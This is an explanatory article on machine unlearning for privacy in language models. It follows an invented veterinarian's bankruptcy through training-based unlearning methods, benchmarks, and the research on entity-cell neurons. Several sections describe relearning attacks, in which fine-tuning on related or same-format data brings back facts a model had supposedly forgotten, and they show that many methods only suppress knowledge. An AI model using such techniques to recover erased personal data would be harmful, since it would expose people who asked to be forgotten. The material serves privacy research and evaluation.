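# Can a model unlearn a person who can still be identified from shared attributes?

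## What a model knows about a person, and what forgetting them could mean

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. The original motive was privacy, since people may want their details removed from a model that was trained on them. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, those details are often facts about named people, and researchers mostly test unlearning by asking about these people by name. But a profession, a town and a year of birth can also identify someone, and a model may connect these attributes with one another, or with other facts about the person, without using the name. If engineers remove the part of a model that represents a person, but the model can still identify that person from a combination of ordinary attributes, has it forgotten them?

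Ilse Varga is an invented person, born in 1971, who works as a veterinarian in a town of 40,000 people in a country of 10 million. She went bankrupt in 2009 and wants that fact erased. She does not ask anyone to remove her birth year, profession or town, which are not secret.

Her request reaches the developer after training has finished. In the process that Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, a developer releases a model, people who suspect that their data went into it send requests, and the developer changes the model and releases a new version. (Erasure is one of the rights that people exercise most often under European data protection law, according to the law firm Matheson in *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*.) The developer could delete every document about Varga and retrain the model from scratch, but this is too expensive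 to be practical for large models, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. The developer would also have to retrain again for the next request. Researchers are therefore interested in changing the existing model instead.

### Three links to one bankruptcy

A model may hold at least three kinds of link that bear on Varga's request.

| Link | A question that uses it |
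|---|---|
| From name to fact | When did Ilse Varga go bankrupt? |
| From description to name | Which vet in that town was born in 1971? |
| From attribute to attribute | Did that vet go bankrupt? |

A forward lookup goes from a name to a fact, and a reverse lookup goes from an attribute back to the person who has it. A description query is a question that refers to someone by attributes, not by name. If the query is for another attribute, as in the last row, the answer doesn't have to include the name either.

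A model can learn different links from different texts. A court notice that gives Varga's name followed by the bankruptcy would support the link from name to fact. A professional register that lists vets by town and birth year, with the names at the end, would support the link from description to name. A local newspaper report on the bankruptcy of "the vet by the station" would link one attribute to another without naming her. A developer who searched the training data for her name would miss that report, even though it is clearly about her.

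A user can also combine the links by asking for the vet's name and then asking about that name. A model can take both steps in a single reply.

### The parts of a model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and organized into a stack of layers. The model represents each token in the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute the probability of each possible next token.

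Most layers contain a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of vectors. The first detects a pattern in the vector arriving from the layer below. The strength of the match is a single number, the neuron's activation. The block multiplies the second vector by this number and adds the result to what it passes on. So a neuron that responds to the tokens of "Barack Obama" can add a signal that later layers use to retrieve facts about Obama.

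This design has no reserved place for Ilse Varga that an engineer could look up and wipe. For some famous people, though, Yona and colleagues found single neurons that come close to being such a place. When they reversed the sign of one neuron's activation in the model Qwen2.5-7B, the model lost most of its recall of facts about Obama but kept nearly all of its recall of facts about Donald Trump. They searched only popular people and places, and their evidence was weaker in other models, so a country vet like Varga may well have no neuron of her own.

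Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many current models produce before answering. A model that receives only a description of a person can write down the person's name in its reasoning and then continue as if the user had supplied it.

### Unlearning, editing and the list of things to forget

An unlearning method typically works with two sets of examples. The forget set holds what the method should remove, such as questions and answers about Varga's bankruptcy. The retain set holds what it should preserve, such as facts about other vets and general knowledge. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the person's data. Researchers can build this reference in small experiments, but seldom for a large commercial model.

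Knowledge editing changes a few chosen weights so that the model gives a different answer about a specific fact. According to Qiu and colleagues, an editor decides in advance what the model should hold afterwards, whereas unlearning removes something without necessarily replacing it. An edit might make a model answer that Varga has never been bankrupt. After ideal unlearning, the model would respond as it would about any vet whose finances it had never read about. But the techniques overlap, and a developer can use editing tools to try to make a model forget.

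Both need someone to specify the target, which is hard. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing particular facts from removing an entire person or thing. The second task targets everything the model holds about the person, which nobody can list in advance, so the forget set is at best a good sample. The researchers tested five unlearning methods on invented authors. In Llama-2-7B, the larger of their two models, every method erased the author more thoroughly when it received the exact questions from training than when it received questions the model had generated about the author.

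Varga is in a worse position than those researchers, because she cannot see what the model memorized. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, imitated her situation with 20 invented authors. Their model had memorized ten facts about each, and they used five of the ten as the forget set. The unlearning method was gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse so that the given answers become less likely. The average probability of the correct answer went as follows:

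| Facts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| About the same authors, left off the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

Forgetting half of what the model held about an author did not spread to the other half. The remaining facts faded about as much as facts about complete strangers, almost entirely because of general damage to the model.

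Requesting the removal of too many facts also did harm. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability for other authors' facts fell to 0.412, while the requested facts ended only slightly lower than before, at 0.292. If Varga lists the bankruptcy but leaves out the forced sale of her practice, the sale will probably stay in the model. If she lists everything she can think of, the unlearning may damage the model's recall of facts about other people.

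### Cutting one link and leaving the others

Even if the forget set is right and the model no longer answers "When did Ilse Varga go bankrupt?", the other links may remain. They are less closely joined in a language model than they are for a human reader, who sees that they all concern one woman and one event.

A model can learn to recall a description from a name without learning to recall the name from the description. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities that always put the name before the description. The largest version of the model reproduced the description exactly in 50% of cases when given the name, but never produced the name when given the description. It also rated the right name no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a milder form of this effect with real people. It could name a celebrity's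 parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

If that were still the whole story, Varga could take some comfort from it, because a model that had only read her name first would be of little use to someone who starts from a description. Newer models have closed much of the gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models about facts from Wikipedia in both directions. Of the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning before the answer shrank the difference from nine percentage points to two. When the researchers offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. So the reverse connection is often there even when a model fails to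 use it. (Wikipedia is kind to models, however. Even within it they recalled facts from rarely visited pages much less reliably, and Varga has no page at all.)

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may store that fact as two separate entries. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained to answer reversed questions. Accuracy on those questions fell to zero unless training sometimes required the model to predict the item that came first in the original sentence. Inside the models, the vectors for a fact and for its reverse lay far apart, as they would if training had added a second entry. The models were small, and the tests could detect only simple (linear) relations between the vectors, so they may have missed a more complicated connection. Still, two separate entries would explain why a method that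 damages one can miss the other.

Unlearning can stop a model from giving a person's attributes yet leave it able to name the person from an attribute. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on the profiles of 60 invented people, then applied unlearning methods to five of them. One comparison included only the pairs of person and attribute that the model had answered correctly in both directions before unlearning. After a method that changes only weights important for language, the three sizes of Qwen3-VL gave the attribute for a person in 17%, 40% and 4% of cases, but still gave the person for an attribute in 67%, 100% and 60%. Five people is a small sample, and in some other models the imbalance ran the opposite way. Which way it runs hardly matters for Varga, because a developer who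 tests one kind of question learns little about the other.

The link from attribute to attribute is the hardest to test, because a model can work out who the vet is and then recall a fact about her, or it can associate the attributes directly. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, found signs of both. Their multiple-choice questions describe a person by one trait, without the name, and ask for another trait. They first unlearned Elon Musk from Qwen3-8B. Their most effective method reduced the overlap between the model's replies to direct questions and the correct answers from 0.31 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the model still solved 65% of the nameless questions it had solved before unlearning, and in 92% of cases it wrote Musk's name in its reasoning. It had lost much of the link from his name to the facts but kept the link from the description to his name almost intact.

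The model never named little-known people in its reasoning, but it still chose the right trait 60–90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu take this as evidence of direct associations between attributes. Some of the correct answers could be guesses, since a model that had never read about a person might pick the likeliest option from what it knows about similar people. Only a comparison with a model retrained without the person's data would distinguish guesses from associations. Maharjan and Liu also told Qwen3-8B not to name the person in its reasoning on 50 questions that omitted the name and that it had previously answered correctly, and its accuracy dropped to 63%. Naming the person evidently helps, although the instruction may have disturbed the reasoning in other ways.

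Varga is much closer to the little-known people than to Musk. If a model directly associates her other attributes with the bankruptcy, it can answer "Did that vet go bankrupt?" with "yes". Her name would then not appear in the question, the reasoning or the answer, so a filter for her name would let the exchange through.

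## Training a model to stop answering about a person

The most common way to make a model forget Ilse Varga's bankruptcy is to train it further. The developer writes questions and answers about the bankruptcy, chooses a loss (a number that training minimizes), and adjusts the model's weights through training until it stops giving those answers. The methods in this section differ mainly in their loss.

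### From gradient ascent to NPO

In ordinary training, the loss for a question x with answer y is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the answer. In the formulas below, p_old is this probability before unlearning, and p_new is its current value during unlearning. E_forget and E_retain are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss:

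L_GA = E_forget[log p_new(y|x)]

A logarithm has no lowest value, so training can always reduce this loss further by making an unlikely answer even less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. A developer can stop training early, but the researchers found no reliable pattern in when to stop.

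*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to set the right strength of unlearning. They applied gradient ascent to two sizes of Llama 3.2 that had learned about invented actors, and scored the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100. In the smaller model, the score for the actors to be forgotten fell from 79.5 to 34.7, but the score for the actors to be kept fell almost as far, from 80.5 to 36.3. In the larger model, both scores barely changed.

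Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = E_forget[log p_new(y|x)] − α · E_retain[log p_new(y|x)]

The number α sets the weight of the retain set. If the retain set contains questions about other vets, training lowers the probability of Varga's bankruptcy date while maintaining the probability of correct answers about those vets.

A developer can also use the old model's behaviour as the standard, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

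L_KL = E_forget[log p_new(y|x)] + λ · E_retain[KL(p_new(·|x) ‖ p_old(·|x))]

The penalty is zero when the new model gives every possible continuation the same probability as the old one did, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Ma and colleagues found that training on correct retain-set answers limited the damage better than this penalty did. *Opt-Out* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2025) similarly penalizes the distance of the model's weights from their starting values. Other methods change only chosen layers.

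Refusal training replaces the answer with a stock reply:

L_refuse = −E_forget[log p_new("I don't know"|x)]

This is ordinary training on a new answer, so the loss can't fall below zero. In a common variant, the developer trains the model to prefer the refusal to the old answer. Ma and colleagues tested this variant on invented authors. The model's replies then had almost no overlap with the correct answers (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the knowledge was still largely there. The average probability of a correct answer was 0.35, compared with 0.0009 after gradient ascent.

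Refusals can also reveal that there was something to forget. When Savelli and colleagues asked for a forgotten actor's date of birth, the retrained reference model made up a wrong date, while the model with refusal training said it was not well-versed in the subject. If a model guesses about other vets' finances but declines to discuss Varga's, a user may conclude that she has something to hide.

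Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the old answer as an example of what not to say, and drops the refusal:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · E_forget[log σ(−β log(p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)))]

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The same loss can take a simpler form:

L_NPO = (2/β) · E_forget[log(1 + (p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x))^β)]

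The ratio approaches zero as p_new does, so the loss levels off at zero instead of falling forever. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2p_new^β / (p_new^β + p_old^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes improbable, so answers that are already improbable change the weights less. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. When β is very small, the factor stays close to 1 for longer, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

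### One training example about Ilse Varga

Suppose the forget set contains the question "When did Ilse Varga go bankrupt?" with the answer "2009", and the model initially gives this answer a probability of 0.8. For simplicity, suppose also that "2009" is a single token and β is 1. The model computes probabilities from a score for each token, and the "push" in the table is how strongly the loss drives down the score of "2009".

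| Probability of "2009" | Gradient ascent: loss | Gradient ascent: push | NPO: loss | NPO: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.008 | −4.83 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest when there is almost nothing left to remove. NPO has nearly stopped by then.

In both losses, x is a question from the forget set that uses Varga's name, and neither loss contains a description of her. Training makes "2009" improbable after the words of that question, perhaps by changing how the model responds to "Ilse Varga". The model's answer to "Did the vet born in 1971 go bankrupt?" may change as a side effect, but neither loss requires it to.

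The retain set may even preserve a link that Varga would like to weaken. If it includes the question "Which vets practise in that town?", a KL penalty penalizes the model for naming her less often than before.

Forget sets commonly rely on names. When Ma and colleagues had a model generate questions about a person, they kept only those that contained the name, and Savelli and colleagues required the full name in every question-and-answer pair. This makes it clear who each question is about. A developer could add questions that describe the person instead of naming them, but ten attributes can form 1,023 combinations, not counting rewordings.

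*UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) takes combinations of personal details into account. Its list of details includes bankruptcy filings, and it calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 for details that a model exposes together. It then scales the loss by that score, so training pushes harder on examples with riskier combinations. This works with gradient ascent, refusal-style preference training and NPO. The scaling doesn't add examples that describe the person without naming them.

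### How researchers test whether a person is gone

The standard test is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, introduced in 2024. It consists of 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors appear nowhere else, researchers can easily build a retrained reference by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

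TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the reference model respond differently to questions about the forgotten authors. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues removed 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with an added retain-set loss passed while keeping the model useful. The retain-set loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserved the usual sentence patterns, so the model gave fluent wrong answers, as the reference model does.

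A few TOFU questions start from a description, such as those that give an author's place and date of birth and ask for the full name (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning*). But these questions are also in the forget set, so a good score on them doesn't show that forgetting spreads to descriptions outside it.

Other tests use different people or a different scope:

| Test | People or things to forget | What it leaves untested |
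|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 200 invented authors | Knowledge from the model's original training; descriptions outside the forget set |
| FAME | 1,000 invented actors, in five languages | Knowledge from the original training; questions without the full name |
| RWKU | 200 famous real people | Obscure people; comparison with a retrained reference |
| ELUDe, the dataset released with Opt-Out | Entire entities | Any knowledge that its questions miss |

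FAME comes closest to Varga's request in that one version requires the model to forget some facts about a person and keep others, just as Varga wants to erase her bankruptcy but not her profession. RWKU is more realistic because it uses real people. But according to Ma and colleagues, it still tests particular pieces of knowledge, not whether the model has forgotten the person entirely.

In *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) built another test, which uses disguised prompts and looks for implicit knowledge that earlier scores missed. Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cascade* that most unlearning research still counts a fact as forgotten once the model stops stating it directly. They warn that rephrased questions or contextual clues may bring it back.

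### Why a good average may not help Varga

TOFU normally gives the unlearning method the exact questions from training. Varga's developer wouldn't have them, and this matters most for NPO, the method that does best on TOFU. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, NPO (plus a retain-set loss) reached a forget quality of 0.53 with the exact questions, the highest of their five methods. With 20 questions that the model had generated about the same author, it reached 0.09, the lowest, and the average probability of a correct answer rose from 0.03 to 0.51.

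NPO may do little to facts that are missing from the list, partly because its updates shrink once the listed answers are gone. This shrinking also makes NPO stable. Gradient ascent doesn't slow down, and it damages both listed and unlisted facts. With the generated questions, it reduced the probability of a correct answer to 0.04.

Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the generated questions with exact ones, keeping the total at 20. As the share of exact questions rose, most methods made the model forget more, with little change in its general ability. Generating more questions worked less well. Going from 10 questions to 40 roughly doubled their coverage, measured by similarity to the exact questions, but took an average of 36 rounds of questioning instead of one. Most methods also harmed the model more with the longer lists.

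Varga's bankruptcy would also have entered the model during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text, whereas the invented authors entered during a short round of fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues compared the two cases, using celebrities as the people learned in pretraining. When they unlearned an invented person, three of the five methods damaged knowledge about other invented people more than general knowledge. They found no such gap with celebrities and concluded that knowledge from fine-tuning is more fragile. This evidence is indirect because it concerns damage to knowledge about people who weren't being unlearned, but relearning experiments support the same conclusion.

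Averages can also hide the people whose data is hardest to remove. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested this on data including emails from the Enron Corporation. By "minority" they mean data with a rare value, which need not belong to a demographic group. In the emails, Houston's area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown's once. They trained GPT-2 and made it unlearn a random set of emails with phone numbers, then repeated the experiment after changing the area code in each of those emails to the rarest one.

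The researchers measured leakage with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. The leakage score compares an attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a retrained reference, so zero is ideal. With one attack, the score after gradient ascent was 0.15 for the original emails and 0.24 for the altered ones. The two sets differed only in the area code, so the rarity of the altered code must explain the gap. A similar gap existed before any unlearning, when the scores were 0.30 and 0.45, which suggests that the model had memorized the emails with the rare code more strongly.

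Across the methods, attacks and datasets tested, rare data usually leaked at least 20% more. There were exceptions with Llama-2, where gradient ascent overshot the reference by more for ordinary emails than for rare ones. The experiments didn't include descriptions of people, but documents about a small-town vet are likely to contain many rare values, so Varga could be worse off than a method's average score suggests.

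### Relearning as a test of the weights

A model that no longer answers a question may still hold the answer in its weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. Applied to Varga, this definition requires the weights after unlearning to be the same, apart from random variation, as they would be if she had gone bankrupt in 2010.

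Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger devised a relearning test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts (628 in their experiments).
4. Test it on the other 157.

Step 3 can't teach the model the facts tested in step 4. If the model answers those questions correctly, the facts were still in its weights and unlearning had only suppressed them.

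One study tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts the model's internal vectors when it reads text on the unwanted topic. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts from pretraining, measured after the same fine-tuning, so the methods had suppressed nearly all of these facts rather than removed them.

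The results were different for the birthdays of invented people, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, recovery was below 35%, close to guessing on four-option questions. After RMU, recovery was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to undo. If so, unlearning looks more effective on TOFU and FAME than it would be for Varga.

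Another experiment resembles a case where a few people ask to be forgotten. Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some people's birthdays and keep answering about others. They restricted which layers could change so that the hidden birthdays would stay in the weights. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

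Those experiments are now two years old, and some newer methods do much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B with multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks:

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Their best combination | 25.9% | 31.6% |

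The best combination lowered the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%. Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the directions in which the model's internal vectors vary. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many examples share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the vectors along these shared directions, so fine-tuning on a handful of examples can reverse the change for all the examples that share them. Their method removes the shared directions from the calculation of the loss, so that unlearning changes the vectors along other directions, where the change is harder to reverse. They tested it on hazardous knowledge and historical dates, and it is not yet known whether it works as well for facts about a person.

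Other recent results are mixed. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an attacker who fine-tuned an unlearned model on part of the forget set recovered little beyond that part, although the method was still vulnerable to some fine-tuning on unrelated data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares models unlearned by several methods with a model trained only on the retain set. NPO allowed the least recovery, and with a different rule for updating the weights, the NPO model stayed close to the retain-only model throughout.

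In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), by contrast, relearning tended to restore the most accuracy where unlearning had looked most successful. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU had reduced accuracy nearly to chance, and relearning raised it by 28 percentage points. A rebound isn't always a sign that the model still held the facts, however. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the same model, and relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by 17 points but also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%, so much of the recovery was probably a repair of general ability.

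A model can recover a person's name even when nobody is trying to attack it. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten TOFU authors, fine-tuned copies of it, and then tested the copies on questions that give a birthplace and birth date and ask for the name. They fine-tuned some copies on other questions about the same ten authors, with their names included, and others on questions about different authors in the same format as the test, such as "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei...?"

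Training on questions about different authors, in the same format as the forgotten questions, brought back more of the forgotten names than training on extra facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the same-format questions restored some names, while the extra facts restored none. Yoon and colleagues found that training on same-format questions changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would. Unlearning seems to have suppressed a type of answer along with the names, so training on that type of answer restored some of them. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning largely prevented the names from returning.

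The experiment used invented authors and an old model, Llama-2-7B, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. But it could still affect Varga. A developer might make a model unlearn her name and later fine-tune it on a professional register, with questions such as "Which vet in this town was born in 1965?" The model may then start naming her again, even though none of the new examples mentions her.

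## Whether a model has a dedicated representation of a person

Unlearning by training changes whichever weights reduce the loss, and these may not be the ones that matter. If one identifiable part of the model stood for Ilse Varga, a developer could remove that part and leave the rest alone. Such a part would be a dedicated representation: a neuron, a direction or a small group of weights that serves one particular person or thing. (A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that a model can add, strongly or weakly, to the vectors it passes from layer to layer.)

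Neuroscientists have long debated a similar idea about the brain, the grandmother-cell hypothesis, which holds that a single neuron can represent something as complex as your grandmother. The usual alternative is that a pattern of activity across many neurons represents a person, and each of those neurons also helps to represent other people. In that case, losing one neuron would slightly blur many memories without erasing any of them.

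An artificial network is easier to study than a brain because researchers can read and change every neuron. Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells, single neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing and give access to facts about it. They tested 200 famous entities: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organizations and 64 others, mostly titles of films and television series.

### How to find a candidate cell

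For each entity, the researchers gave the model short phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded the activation of every neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they also ran 399 generic prompts and rescaled each activation:

z = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is the neuron's activation, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the generic prompts. A z of 10 means that the neuron is ten standard deviations above its usual level. The stability score then combines the z values from all the phrases about one entity:

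S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell. Suppose three neurons respond to two phrases about the same person as follows:

| Neuron | z, first phrase | z, second phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 12.5 |
| C | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 40 |

Neuron A ranks first because its response is both strong and steady. Neuron B's response is just as strong on average, but it responds mainly to the second phrase, so it may be detecting something other than the person. Neuron C's response is steady but weak.

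Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, which makes the score fragile. If C's values had been 1.99 and 2.01, its score would have been 400, higher than A's. The model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-7B, has more than half a million neurons, and some of them will give nearly the same value twice by chance. Researchers can therefore use the score only to nominate candidates, and have to change a candidate to find out whether it matters.

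Still, the candidate neurons in Qwen2.5-7B showed consistent patterns. The model has 28 layers, and 99% of the top neurons were in the first six (layers 0 to 5). The two exceptions were for *Power* and *Saw*, titles that are also everyday words. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, number 10941 in layer 2. The name "Paris", written in several scripts, also led to a single neuron. When the researchers repeated the search in the chat version of the model, which had been trained further, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron.

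### Turning a cell down and turning it up

Yona and colleagues first tried to suppress each cell by multiplying its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. They scored recall so that 1 is the model's normal level, using prompts with unfamiliar names as the baseline for not knowing the person. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. The model still wrote fluently.

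Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this check, meaning that suppressing them caused a substantial loss for the matching entity without destabilizing the model. Cells for people passed less often (26 of 48, or 54%) than cells for other entities (105 of 152, or 69%). The cells for Abraham Lincoln and Thomas Jefferson passed, but those for George Washington and Elizabeth II did not. The list of people is also loosely defined. It includes Thor and several bare names, such as David, Paul and Peter, which all passed. A cell for "Peter" could just as easily represent the name as any particular Peter.

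The second experiment tested whether a cell could bring facts back when the name was missing:

1. Take a question that the model can answer, such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?", and replace the name with "X".
2. Set the model's internal vector at "X" to an average over many entities, so that it represents nobody in particular.
3. Activate the Obama cell at that position.
4. Check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most probable next tokens.

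The model passed in 63.3% of 109 cases. It passed in only 1.8% with the average vector alone, and in the same share when the researchers activated another entity's neuron. One neuron was usually enough, since 41 of 79 entities passed with only the top neuron and 42 passed with the top five.

The 63.3% is probably optimistic. The researchers tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best result, and the largest strength pushed the neuron 200 times as far from the average as the name does. The experiment therefore shows what a neuron can do when amplified, which may be more than it normally does. But the controls are so much lower that the neuron must provide information about who "X" is.

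Other models gave much weaker results. The table shows how many of the same 200 entities passed each test. The activation test is stricter here because, besides a correct token in the top five, it required the answer to become clearly more probable than under the controls.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
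| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Even the successes in OLMo were less selective, because turning down one entity's cell also reduced recall of the control entity. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the candidate cells were again mostly in early layers, but activating the Obama cell had little effect. A developer can't assume that a method based on entity cells will work in another model.

### Reversing a neuron is not deleting it

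Multiplying a neuron's activation by zero removes its contribution to what the model passes on, while multiplying it by −3 reverses that contribution and triples its size.

The difference matters if other neurons also help to identify the person. Suppose later layers need an "Obama" signal of at least 5 to retrieve facts about Obama. Normally the signal is 10, with 4 from the cell and 6 from other neurons. If the cell is set to zero, the signal is 6 and the model still recalls the facts. If the cell is set to −3 times its normal level, it contributes −12, so the total is −6 and recall fails. In this example, a negative value in the cell prevents recall even though the model can recall the facts without the cell.

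Yona and colleagues describe suppression as a test of whether a cell is necessary. Their range of multipliers passes through zero, but the results they state are for −3, which can't establish necessity. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off and found that it usually takes changes to many of them before a model gets a fact wrong, which suggests that zeroing one neuron is often not enough. Their finding is about facts in general, so the Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B could still be an exception.

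Setting the neuron to zero would be closer to what Varga is asking for than reversing it. Reversing it would leave the model with an active mechanism that works against recalling her, which a model that had never read about her wouldn't have.

### Access to facts and storage of facts

When Yona and colleagues suppressed the Obama cell, they changed one activation while the model was running. The weights did not change, so every fact about Obama was still in the model, but the model could no longer access those facts from his name.

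The activation experiment also suggests that most of the facts are stored outside the cell. The cell adds the same vector for every question, but the right answers about Obama's spouse and his birthplace are different. Later layers must use their own weights to combine the vector with the question and produce the right answer. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points to knowledge spread across the rest of the network.

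The vector may hold some facts itself, though. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes. It found that the first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. Layers 2 to 6 then turn the name into a vector that already indicates the sport, before the model has used the question. Later layers move that information to the position where the model writes its answer. An entity cell could add a vector that contains a few such attributes, along with a signal for who the person is.

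Either way, removing a cell would leave the later weights intact. Anything else that produced a similar vector, such as another neuron or a clue in the question, could still lead the model to the facts. If Varga had a cell, silencing it might stop the model from answering "When did Ilse Varga go bankrupt?" without removing the fact from the weights, which is suppression by the standard of the relearning tests.

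### A cell for a name or a cell for a person

The variants that led to Obama's cell were all forms of his name. Yona and colleagues located every cell at the last token of a name and didn't test descriptions such as "the 44th president", so their results don't show whether silencing a person's cell would also stop the model from answering questions that leave out the name.

Some cells on the list may respond partly to a word in the name. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top cell, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. In each pair, both names end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured activation. The word doesn't fully determine the cell, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. But a candidate cell for Ilse Varga might be a cell for the surname, and silencing it would then affect everyone else called Varga.

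Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is clearly tied to a name rather than a person. It adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is in layer 28, near the end of the model, where it helps produce the answer. An engineer who found it by studying questions about the Gospel might mistake it for a representation of the author.

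Entity cells are in early layers, which is another reason to expect that descriptions could bypass them. Nanda and colleagues found that Pythia looked up an athlete's sport using the name and not the text before it. They also found that early layers work mostly on the last few tokens. A description such as "the vet in that town who was born in 1971" spreads its clues over a whole phrase. If the model identifies the person only in layer 10, it cannot then activate a neuron in layer 2 at the same token, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

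Silencing the cell might still block the facts if the model then wrote down the name, because the name would pass through layer 2 as a new token. This would apply to a model that names people in its reasoning, as Qwen3-8B did with Elon Musk in ShadowBench. Silencing the cell wouldn't stop a model from directly associating Varga's profession and town with her bankruptcy.

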